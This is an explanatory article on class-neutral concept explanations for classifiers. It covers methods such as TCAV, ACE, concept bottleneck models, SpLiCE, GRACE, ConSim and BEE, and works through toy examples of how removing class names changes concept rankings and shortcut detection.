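# Class-neutral concept explanations: what they show about a classifier and what they do not

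## Classifiers, concepts and the reason to leave out the class name

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Many of the best-known classifiers learn from ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, including "fire truck". A concept explanation tries to state what makes a classifier more likely to choose a class. It does this using concepts, which are words or short phrases with a clear meaning, such as "firefighter" or "striped".

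In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) published a list of concepts for an image classifier's "fire truck" class, with "firefighter" and "hydrant spraying" near the top. "Fire truck" itself is absent because they filtered out concepts that relate to any of the classes. They call the remaining concepts "class-neutral". Such a list can expose a classifier that relies on the crew instead of the vehicle, but it can also mislead because it doesn't show how much the vehicle itself counted.

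### How a word gets a score

In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide a visual classifier into a feature extractor and a classifier head. The feature extractor converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is typically hundreds of entries long. The head is usually a single linear layer at the end of the network. It holds another list of numbers, called the class weight vector, for each class. To score a class, the layer multiplies the embedding and the class weight vector entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product), often adding a constant for that class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

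Everything the last layer has learned about fire trucks is therefore in one weight vector and perhaps one constant. The boundary between two classes depends on the difference between their weight vectors, so a feature that raises both scores equally does not help separate them. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains this using lions and tigers.

A human reader cannot interpret the entries of these vectors, but a shared image-text space makes it possible to describe the vectors in words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for texts, which both produce embeddings of the same length. Training computes the similarity of every image in a batch to every caption and adjusts the encoders so that true pairs score higher than false ones. After training, the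 embeddings of a photograph of a firefighter and the word "firefighter" are close together.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

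CLIP can act as a classifier with no further training. One writes a phrase such as "a photo of a fire truck" for each class, changing only the class name, then encodes the phrases and uses the resulting text embeddings as class weight vectors. CLIP scales all its embeddings to length one and adds no constants, so a class score is a cosine similarity times a fixed factor. Because the class weight vectors are in the same space as word embeddings, one can compare them with any word, including words that name no class.

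Here is the whole procedure with made-up embeddings of two numbers each. A photograph of a fire crew at work has the embedding (0, 2). The class weight vector for "fire truck" is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "American lobster" is (0.8, −0.6). The fire truck score is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the lobster score is −1.2, so the classifier answers "fire truck". The text embedding of "firefighter" is (0.28, 0.96), and its cosine similarity with the photograph is 0.96. Comparing three words with the two class weight vectors gives this:

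| Word | Text embedding | Similarity to "fire truck" weights | Similarity to "American lobster" weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire truck | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| firefighter | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | −0.35 |
| shrimp | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.96 |

The class's own name heads the fire truck column, as one would expect. Strike it out and "firefighter" leads.

Păduraru and colleagues start each class weight vector at the embedding of the class name and then train the layer on labelled pictures. In the toy example, the fire truck vector would have started at (0.8, 0.6), where its similarity to "firefighter" was 0.80, and training would have raised that to 0.94. Photographs of trucks with their crews could easily cause such a rise. But most of the similarity was there before training, because text encoders place related words near each other. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free,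 Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of "goldfish", whose neighbours might include "freshwater", "fins" and "orange". A high similarity between a word and a class weight vector therefore reflects both the language model's associations with the name and what the classifier learned from pictures, and the number alone does not show how much comes from each.

A second problem is that an ordinary classifier, trained only on pictures and class numbers, has no text encoder. Sammani and colleagues point out that its embeddings and those of a text model lie in different spaces and can differ in length, so comparing them directly makes no sense. Someone first has to train a mapping from one space to the other, and the explanation is only as good as that mapping.

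### Concept attribution since 2018

Concept attribution scores each concept by how strongly it is tied to a class or to one prediction. The practice is older than CLIP. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) had no text encoder that could turn "striped" into a vector, so in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* they built the vector from pictures. In their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The network processes both sets, and a simple linear classifier learns to distinguish them using the activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

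To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", TCAV checks for each zebra picture whether a tiny step along the concept activation vector would raise the zebra score. It does this by computing a directional derivative, the dot product of the class score's gradient and the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. Even random photographs yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5.

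Stripes turned out to be important for classifying zebras, and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was important for aprons, although nobody had asked the network to learn it. Words also had a practical advantage over saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark influential pixels. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

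A concept can avoid naming the class under study and still name another class. Kim and colleagues found the concept "Siberian husky" important for dogsleds, and "Siberian husky" is itself an ImageNet class. Their report that none of their concepts was among the networks' class labels is therefore not quite right.

The main criticism of TCAV is that it assumes a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the problem with four animals: tigers and zebras, which have stripes, and lions and cows, which do not. A network can separate the four classes perfectly with flat boundaries and still have no single flat boundary that separates the striped animals from the other two, because its training did not reward sorting animals by stripes.

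An analyst using TCAV also has to think of the right concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) automated this step with ACE, a method they introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE takes about 50 pictures of a class, cuts each into segments at three levels of detail and groups the segments that the network represents similarly. It then discards outliers and ranks the groups by TCAV score. For police vans, the important groups included the tyre and the police logo. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the basketball training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

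ACE's concepts are groups of image segments, and people have to name them. When 30 participants each described such groups in one word, on average 56% of them used the most frequent word or a synonym of it. That is decent agreement, but a one-word label hides some disagreement about what the segments show.

### Building the concepts into the model

TCAV and ACE explain a network after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in. It first scores a set of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts, image-concept similarities from CLIP replace human annotation, and a linear last layer combines the concept scores into class scores. One can then see which concepts raised a class score and by how much.

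This design is meant to guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier computes rather than just sounding plausible. Tan et al. (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, contrast bottleneck models with explanation methods that lack this guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because of leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names mean. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023) identifies what makes leakage possible. A concept is either present or absent, but the bottleneck represents it with a non-discrete score, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.73 can carry information unrelated to the concept's name.

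The most direct way to check an explanation is to intervene by adding or removing a concept, in the input or inside the model, and see whether the prediction changes. The paper that introduced ACE included such an experiment, in which removing the five most important concepts from test pictures made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. Cosine similarity only measures an association, so it can suggest which intervention to try but should not be relied on for much more.

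### Why take the name out

In the toy table, "fire truck" ranked first among the words for the class "fire truck". This is true, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose that class. Oikarinen and colleagues write that keeping the output classes among the concepts "would defeat the purpose of an explanation", so they delete any concept whose text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the name of any class. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same threshold. Class names would do more harm in a bottleneck model, where a concept called "fire truck" could determine the whole decision and make the other concepts irrelevant. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards every candidate concept that contains a class name, to prevent "data leakage and trivial shortcuts".

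The other reason to leave out the class name comes from the more common sense of "shortcut", which is a feature that a classifier relies on although it does not make anything a member of the class. In the stock example, a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them will fail on a duck in a meadow. A class cannot be a shortcut to itself, so an auditor looking for shortcuts can exclude the class name and anything else that belongs to the class. This is why Păduraru and colleagues filter before they rank.

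Removing the class name and its synonyms is enough to avoid empty explanations such as "it is a fire truck because it looks like a fire truck". Isolating shortcut candidates requires a much stricter filter that also removes every feature that rightly counts towards the class.

Another drawback of filtering is that a class-neutral list ranks concepts against each other, not against the class. The basketball finding was striking because "jersey" ranked above "ball". If "ball" had been left off the list, "jersey" would still have come first, whether the network relied on jerseys heavily or barely used them.

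### Two meanings of "class-neutral"

The term covers two different properties. A concept may be class-neutral because it does not name the class. Or it may be class-neutral because it is causally unrelated to the class, meaning that its presence is no part of what makes something a member. (The word "causally" is a little unfortunate here. Firefighters have plenty to do with fire trucks being where they are, but a truck without a crew is still a fire truck.)

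Păduraru and colleagues remove concepts "related to any actual class" and conclude that the remaining ones are "causally unrelated to all classes". In their example, the forest behind a landbird neither names the bird nor is causally related to its class. The word "striped" also does not name the zebra, but stripes help to define it, so a classifier that uses them relies on the same evidence as a zoologist would.

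The usual filters remove names and kinds but leave parts and typical properties. Sammani and colleagues use one of the stricter filters. For the class "tiger shark", it deletes "tiger", "shark", "fish", "animal", the names of other species in the same category, and synonyms, but it would keep "fins". A reader who assumes that every surviving word is a shortcut will mistake the use of fins to recognise sharks for one.

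Some cases are hard to sort even by hand. Kim and colleagues say the importance of red for fire engines confirms common sense. But a yellow fire engine is still a fire engine, so on a strict reading red is a shortcut, if a mild one. No similarity score can settle this, because the answer depends on what people mean by the class. *AnyBottle* (2026), which reduces a model's concepts to a few dozen, recommends that a human check them against domain knowledge for this sort of reason, since a concept can have a good name and still track a spurious correlation.

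An intervention can establish that a classifier uses a concept, but not whether it should. Ghorbani and colleagues scattered patches of zebra skin over a blank image, and the network classified the result as a zebra. The answer was wrong because there was no zebra, but the network relied on a feature that zebras really have. Each concept list in the cases that follow therefore has to pass two tests. The first is whether its filter removed the names of the class, which can be checked from the filter's rules. The second is whether the remaining words are foreign to the class, which has to be judged word by word.

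## Concept lists that keep the class name: harbours, surgeons and sparse decompositions

Several well-known methods leave the class name in the concept list. They show how the name affects the other words and how removing it changes the explanation for a reader.

### A harbour explained by "harbor"

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a concept bottleneck model called DN-CBM. They object to having a language model propose the concepts, because the image encoder may be unable to detect some of them. Instead, they first look for directions that CLIP already uses and then name them.

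The search uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy its input through a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. With CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, an embedding of 1,024 numbers goes in and the hidden layer has 8,192 units. For an embedding a, training minimises

‖SAE(a) − a‖² + λ‖h(a)‖₁

where SAE(a) is the copy, h(a) is the list of hidden activations (none of them negative) and ‖·‖₁ adds up their sizes. The first term penalises bad copies and the second penalises activity. The training images come from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, and the autoencoder sees no labels. Each hidden unit ends up with a dictionary vector, which is what the unit adds to the copy when it is active.

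To name the units, Rao and colleagues encode the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder. Each unit gets the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its dictionary vector. They use the classes only after naming the units, when they train a linear layer to predict the class from the unit activations. They penalise the layer's weights so that each class depends on few units.

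With the ResNet-50 encoder, DN-CBM is about as accurate as an ordinary linear layer on CLIP's embeddings. It correctly classifies 72.9% of ImageNet pictures and 53.5% of those in Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, compared with 73.3% and 53.4% for the linear layer. The bottleneck model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which deletes class names, reaches 67.5% and 49.0%. The two bottleneck models also differ in where their concepts come from and how they detect them, so the gap between them does not show how much accuracy is lost by deleting names.

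To explain a whole class, Rao and colleagues average each concept's contribution over the pictures of that class. The list for "cliff" includes "rocks", "canyon" and "gibraltar", but also "cliffs", and "harbor" is among the top concepts for "harbor". They left such words in because they assume that nobody knows the class labels when the units are named. That assumption is reasonable for a bottleneck meant to serve any later task, but someone who knows the classes can filter a 20,000-word list strictly, as a later case shows.

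"Harbor" in the harbour list shows that CLIP already had a direction for harbours and that the classifier uses it. It does not show what activates that unit, which might be masts, water or cranes, so a unit with a plausible name can still contain a shortcut. Rao and colleagues show a lagoon that DN-CBM misclassified as a natural lake, with "canoeing" as the top concept, although the picture contains no canoe. In another example, the model classified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal partly because of "plane", although the picture contains no plane.

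In a model like this, one has to delete the unit itself, because removing the class name from the vocabulary only gives the unit a different name. Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary of a model with two units of that name, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. The nearest remaining words were "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of the matching type. The units, their weights and the model's predictions do not depend on these names. If "bridge" were a class, the filtered list would be class-neutral, but "prague" would stand for a bridge detector, and readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier relies on views of Prague.

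Rao and colleagues did delete units in another experiment. They trained DN-CBM on Waterbirds-100, where every training picture shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, and kept five concepts per class. For landbirds these were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". For waterbirds they were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The test set also contains birds on the wrong background, and the accuracy on those two groups shows how much the model depends on the scenery:

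| Concepts kept | All test pictures | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Bird concepts only | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Other concepts only | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

A filter for every kind of bird would remove words such as "sparrow" and "gull", leaving "forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Apart from "clic", this is a very good list of suspected shortcuts, and the improvement in the second row confirms the suspicion. But the real classifier also used the birds, so it classified most birds on the wrong background correctly. Anyone who saw only the filtered list might think it was like the classifier in the bottom row, which gets most of those birds wrong.

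### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) use words as the directions from the start, without an autoencoder. SpLiCE approximates a picture's embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a dataset of captioned pictures from the web, with some near-duplicates removed.

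CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space, so Bhalla and colleagues first subtract the average image embedding from the pictures and the average word embedding from the words. They then look for weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the picture's embedding and the columns of C are the word embeddings. The second term again limits how many words get any weight, typically to 5 to 20 of the 15,000. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite; it is hard to say what "minus tiger" would be.

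In a sparse sum, a word's weight depends on which other words are available, whereas in the fire truck table each word's cosine similarity was independent of the rest of the list. A made-up example in two dimensions shows how much this matters when someone removes the class name. Suppose the direction to explain is (0.707, 0.707) and the word "harbor" has exactly this embedding. "Water" is (1, 0), "boats" is (0, 1) and "marina", a near-synonym of the class name, is (0.8, 0.6). When the penalty λ is very small, the sum has to reproduce the direction almost exactly, and the penalty selects the combination that does so with the smallest total weight.

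| Word | Similarity, scored alone | Weight with the full list | Weight without "harbor" | Weight without "harbor" and "marina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbor | 1.000 | 1.000 | removed | removed |
| marina | 0.990 | 0 | 0.884 | removed |
| water | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| boats | 0.707 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.707 |

Using "harbor" alone takes a total weight of 1, while using "water" and "boats" together takes 1.414, so the decomposition gives all the weight to the class name. When both "harbor" and "marina" are removed, the weights of "water" and "boats" rise from 0 to 0.707 each, while their individual similarities stay at 0.707. Removing the name therefore changes the other words' weights in a joint decomposition, but only moves those words up in an independent ranking.

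In the middle column, the filter removes "harbor" but leaves "marina", which then gets most of the weight, while "water" still gets none. "Water" is as similar to the direction as "boats" is, but it gets zero weight because the other words already cover it. A word's absence from a joint decomposition is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent, and the remaining weights are not very informative unless the filter also removes close relatives of the class name.

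The result also depends on whether a word is removed before or after the weights are computed. Setting "harbor" to zero after computing the weights with the full list leaves nothing, whereas removing "harbor" and "marina" first and solving again gives "water" and "boats" their weights of 0.707. Bhalla and colleagues computed the weights for photographs of faces and then set those of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender barely changed (0.97 to 0.96). If they had removed the two words first and solved again, other words could have captured some of the lost information.

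SpLiCE has no filter for class names, but many are missing from its vocabulary anyway. Bhalla and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes are species, such as "red-breasted merganser", that are hard to describe in one or two common words. Adding the class labels to the vocabulary raised accuracy on ImageNet significantly, so the words available without the labels leave out information that the classifier needs. For the class "curly-coated retriever", the top words include "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This list describes the breed and looks like a class-neutral explanation, but a filter that removes kinds would remove "retriever dog".

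One must also remember what SpLiCE decomposes. Its input is the embedding of a picture, not a class weight vector. For pictures of monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" ranks high, and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation pictures. That makes the flowers a plausible shortcut, but the decomposition only shows that CLIP represents them. A classifier trained on these embeddings could give the flowers no weight at all. (SpLiCE returns later as a rival method in a test of shortcut detection.)

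### GRACE and the volcano

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each picture. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that this misses how concepts relate across pictures. They propose a successor, GRACE, that learns one mapping for all pictures. GRACE computes the cosine similarity between the picture and every word, multiplies each similarity by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one. It then applies a learned transformation that preserves angles and lengths to the weighted sum of word embeddings.

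GRACE is trained to make each rebuilt embedding closest to its own original and to preserve the similarities between pictures, but the rebuilt embedding does not have to equal the original. Further training terms favour few words per picture and similar weights for pictures of the same category. In the ImageNet version, the category is the class label. This complicates using the weights to explain the class, because some of the agreement between the word lists of two volcano pictures may result from the training term that favours similar weights.

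The most active words for "volcano" are "volcano", "chile", "view towards" and "indonesia". For "rickshaw", the list starts with "tokyo", "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery". Peirone and colleagues interpret the place names as a bias that ties objects to locations. In the volcano list, readers have to look past the class name to see this bias, which is a fair argument for filtering the class name out.

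Filtering "volcano" out of a trained GRACE and rescaling the rest multiplies every other weight for that picture by the same factor, because each word's score comes from its own similarity and gate. If "volcano" had half the weight, the weights of "chile" and "indonesia" would both double. The remaining words therefore keep their order, as they would in an independent ranking, even though the weights add up to one. Training GRACE again without the word could produce different gates.

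GRACE preserves more of CLIP than SpLiCE does, but neither preserves all of it. Peirone and colleagues found that CLIP classified 61.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly from the original embeddings, 48.0% from GRACE's reconstructions and 42.9% from SpLiCE's. On faithfulness, which measures how well the reconstructions keep the original predictions, right or wrong, GRACE scored 60.2% and SpLiCE 51.3%. A word list that loses this much of the embedding is at best a partial explanation. Peirone and colleagues leave modelling the rest to future work, and they do not claim a causal link between the decomposition and what the model does.

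### The unexplained remainder

An older method puts a number on what the words fail to cover. In 2018 Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, decomposed the class weight vector itself:

class weight vector = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is the direction of a concept, learned beforehand from labelled examples. A least-squares fit determines the numbers s, and r is the remainder. Multiplying both sides by a picture's embedding splits the class score into one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

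For a picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21.0% of the score, "palm" 7.6%, "tail" 6.6% and "brush" 5.7%. "Sculpture", "sheep" and "flower" together added about 13%. "Tail" and "sheep" make sense if the hedge is shaped like an animal. The remainder contributed 46.0%, more than twice as much as "hedge". If the list left out the remainder, it would look like a complete account of the decision.

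A remainder would be especially useful in a class-neutral list. Suppose a filter in the harbour example left only "water". Its weight would be 0.707 and the remainder would be (0, 0.707), which accounts for half of the original direction's squared length. An independent ranking would also give "water" a score of 0.707, but it would not show that this half is missing. Computing the remainder with and without the class name would show how much the name covered that the words left after filtering cannot.

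However, a small remainder is evidence of a good explanation only when the list of words is short, because with enough words one can reproduce almost any vector, whatever the words mean. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed SpLiCE 512 words per picture, as many as there are numbers in the embedding, it recovered all of CLIP's accuracy, but nobody would read a list that long as an explanation of a photograph.

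### Predicting a classifier from a list that names the class

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) judge explanations by whether they help someone predict a classifier's answer, a property called simulatability. Because studies with people are expensive, they use language models in place of human participants. Their classifiers work on text, and one sorts short biographies into ten occupations.

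The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, first gets a description of the task and, in some versions of the test, a global explanation that lists the important concepts for each class. It may then see 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with an explanation for each. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers on 20 new texts, without explanations for those texts because they could reveal the answers. Half of the 40 texts are ones the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that only worked out each person's true occupation would match the classifier about half the time.

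Concepts here are directions in the classifier's embedding space, and the simulator receives each one as the five words that activate it most. Poché and colleagues compared several ways of finding these directions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each embedding as a sum of non-negative parts, ranked first overall, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below providing no explanation.

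In the printed example, the main concept for "surgeon" consists of the words "surgeon", "neurosurgery", "surgery", "surgeons" and "surgical". For nine of the ten occupations, at least one listed concept contains the class name. The exception is "physician", whose listed concepts include "doctors" but not "physician".

In this example, a filter might also reveal a shortcut that an auditor would want to find. "Dentist" has two concepts. One is "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and the other is "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". With the first removed, the second suggests that the classifier associates Indian names and places with dentists. The strength of the association is unclear because both concepts are marked with a single plus, which covers anything from 5% to 30% of the total importance.

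Poché and colleagues hid the class names in some versions of the test, replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped with the anonymous labels but made no detectable difference with the real ones. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself, without using the concepts, when it had the real labels.

But they describe replacing only the labels, not the words of the concepts. A simulator can identify Class_0 from an explanation that links it to "surgeon", "neurosurgery" and "surgery". In the versions without example texts, a simulator that gets no explanation can only guess among ten anonymous classes and will be right about one time in ten. With the concept lists, it can work out what nearly every label stands for, then classify the biographies from its own knowledge and agree with the classifier about half the time. That large gain would not require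 the explanation to reveal anything about how the classifier decides. The rankings among methods may still be informative, since all the methods were tested the same way, but the gain over no explanation is weak evidence that the concepts describe the classifier's reasoning.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction for explanations that give away the answer, a problem it calls label leakage. Unlike leakage in bottleneck models, label leakage requires only the plain meaning of the words.

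The correction applies when each example has its own explanation. For every example, one checks whether the simulator can predict the classifier's output from the explanation alone, without the input. If it can, the example goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Within each group, one computes

accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input only

and the final score is the plain average of the two differences, however unequal the groups are in size.

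Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90 examples, the simulator is right half the time from the input alone and every time with the explanation, a difference of 0.5. On the other 10, it is right half the time either way, a difference of 0. The unadjusted gain is 0.45, while the adjusted score averages the two groups' differences, giving (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The correction reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it. This is deliberate, as *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* does not treat leakage as a fault in itself. The difference of 0 in the non-leaking group is more useful for judging whether the explanations do more than name the answer.

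The score would need some adaptation for ConSim, where the simulator gets no explanation for the texts it has to predict. One could show the simulator only the concepts of an unnamed class and ask which occupation they belong to. In the printed example, this would probably put nine of the ten occupations in the leaking group, and perhaps "physician" too. Even a list without class names can leak the label completely. Deleting "surgeon", for example, would hardly change the result, because "neurosurgery" and "surgical" identify the occupation just as well.

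## Fire trucks in ImageNet: obtaining and ranking class-neutral concepts

BEE, the method behind the fire truck list, filters out the name of every class in the dataset, along with its broader and narrower terms, before it ranks any concepts. Păduraru and colleagues first posted the method in October 2024, presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year as *ConceptDrift*, called it *WASP* in a later revision and published it as BEE at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

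Păduraru and colleagues define a shortcut as a class-neutral concept, meaning one causally unrelated to all the classes, whose presence in the input significantly changes the classifier's predictions. BEE only approximates this definition, because it filters concepts by relations between words rather than by causal relations, and ranks them by vector similarity rather than by intervening on the input. Its output is therefore a list of possible shortcuts, some of which the researchers later tested with generated images.

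### From photographs to phrases

SpLiCE and DN-CBM use general vocabularies of common words, whereas BEE takes its candidates from the training pictures. GIT-Large, a captioning model, describes the pictures in short sentences. YAKE, a keyword extractor, then selects the top 256 phrases at each of two length settings, three words and five. Each run therefore produces at most 512 phrases, far fewer than the final number for ImageNet, so YAKE presumably ran separately for each class. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, but each dataset needs preparing only once.

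A concept missing from the captions cannot appear in the list, no matter how much the classifier relies on it. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models miss details. They also note that the embedding may not preserve fine pixel-level shortcuts, in which case BEE could not detect them.

Two filters then remove words related to the classes. The first is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. It receives a phrase, a description of what to delete, and a few examples. In one example, the instruction is to delete dogs, and "a golden retriever with a bone" becomes "bone". If the answer contains words not in the original phrase, BEE discards it as a likely hallucination. On Waterbirds, Llama shortened "bird in a bamboo forest" to "bamboo forest" and "bird sitting on a boat" to "boat".

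The second filter uses WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and links each set to broader terms (hypernyms) and narrower terms (hyponyms). "Animal" is a broader term for "bird", and "pelican" is a narrower one. A user first specifies which set or sets correspond to each class. BEE then splits every phrase into words and deletes a word if

- its dictionary form occurs in a class name, or
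- it is a broader or narrower term for any class.

If nothing is left except words like "the" and "with", BEE drops the phrase. Otherwise the remainder becomes a candidate.

These rules remove "fire" and "truck" because they occur in the class name, and "vehicle" because it is a broader term. "Firefighter" stays because it is neither a broader nor a narrower term than "fire truck". The filter does not use WordNet's records of the parts of things, so a part of a fire truck could also stay.

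On Waterbirds, the two filters left 294 candidates. For ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues filtered with WordNet alone, which left 368,170. That is too many to check by hand, and some phrases at the top of other classes' lists are arguably not class-neutral.

### How training changes a class weight vector

BEE trains a new linear layer on embeddings from a fixed encoder (CLIP's ViT-L/14 for pictures) rather than analysing an existing classifier. The weight vector w_k of class k starts at the embedding of the class name, and BEE rescales it to length one after every update. The candidate phrases' embeddings also have length one, so the dot product of a phrase's embedding and a class's weight vector is their cosine similarity. Training the layer takes about two minutes.

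The usual training rule for such a layer shows how a firefighter can get into the fire truck vector. Leaving aside the adjustments that the optimiser makes to each step, one update changes w_k in proportion to

Σ (y_k − p_k) z

The sum runs over the pictures in a batch, where z is a picture's embedding, y_k is 1 if the picture belongs to class k and 0 if not, and p_k is the probability that the layer gives to class k. Suppose the layer gives a picture of a fire truck and its crew a 90% probability of being a fire truck. The prediction is already correct, but the update still adds 0.1 times the embedding to the fire truck vector, including whatever part of the embedding represents the crew. If the layer gave a picture of firefighters without a truck a 30% probability of being a fire truck, the update would subtract 0.3 times that picture's embedding. When the training data contain few pictures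 of firefighters without trucks, the updates remove little of the part that represents the crew.

As the name *ConceptDrift* suggests, the original idea was to observe how the class weight vectors drift away from the class names. But the score uses only the final vectors, so it mixes what training added with the text encoder's associations with the name. Subtracting each phrase's score at the starting weights would easily separate the two.

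Păduraru and colleagues think the listed correlations come more from the dataset than from CLIP. Their main evidence is that some of the concepts also mislead ImageNet classifiers trained independently of CLIP. This is decent evidence about the concepts they tested, but not much evidence about the rest of the list. They describe formally separating the two sources as an open challenge.

### The score

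For class k and a concept with text embedding c, the score is

score(k, c) = w_k · c − min_j (w_j · c)

where the minimum runs over all classes, including k. One takes the concept's similarity to the class and subtracts its lowest similarity to any class. The purpose is to remove concepts that are about equally close to everything.

Suppose there are only three classes, coffeemaker, teapot and fire truck, and two candidate concepts with these made-up similarities:

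| | Coffeemaker | Teapot | Fire truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle", similarity | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| "kettle", score | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 |
| "photo", similarity | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| "photo", score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

"Photo" is fairly similar to all three classes, so subtracting its lowest similarity, 0.19, leaves almost nothing. Ranked by similarity alone, "photo" would come before "kettle" for the class "fire truck", although it hardly helps to tell a fire truck from anything else. "Kettle" has a lowest similarity of −0.10, so it gets a high score for both "coffeemaker" and "teapot". Keeping it makes sense even though two classes share it, because a kettle in the picture could make a classifier more likely to predict either class.

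The project's web page, *bee aware of spuriousness*, gives a different formula, which subtracts the highest similarity to any other class. In the example, "kettle" would score 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 for coffeemaker, below "photo" at −0.01. That version would lose most shared concepts. The published results fit the formula with the minimum. "Kettle" scores 0.41 for coffeemaker in ImageNet, which would be hard to explain if the formula subtracted its similarity to "teapot".

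For a linear layer, moving a picture's embedding a small step in the direction of a concept changes each class score in proportion to the concept's similarity to that class. BEE's score is therefore proportional to the largest advantage that class k gains over any other class. A high score for "firefighter" means that moving toward this concept raises the "fire truck" score relative to at least one of the other 999 classes, but not necessarily relative to "ambulance", which is probably the more important comparison for a photograph of an emergency.

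The minimum also introduces some noise. Two phrases might both have a similarity of 0.25 to "fire truck". If their lowest similarities are −0.05 and −0.12, perhaps to two breeds of dog, their scores are 0.30 and 0.37, and the second phrase ranks higher for a reason unrelated to fire trucks.

BEE also scores how strongly a concept counts against a class. This score is the concept's highest similarity to any class minus its similarity to the class in question, so "kettle" gets 0.32 − (−0.10) = 0.42 as evidence against a fire truck. With only two classes, a concept's score in favour of one class equals its score against the other.

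### Where the list stops

Every class now has a long ranking, and BEE reports only the top of it. To find the cutoff, it removes the zero scores, sorts the rest from high to low and smooths them with a moving average. Then it draws a straight line from the first smoothed score to the last and cuts the list where the curve lies furthest below the line. This is a standard way to find the bend in a curve that falls steeply and then levels off.

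With six made-up scores and no smoothing, the calculation looks like this:

| Rank | Score | Height of the line | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.336 | −0.044 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.272 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0 |

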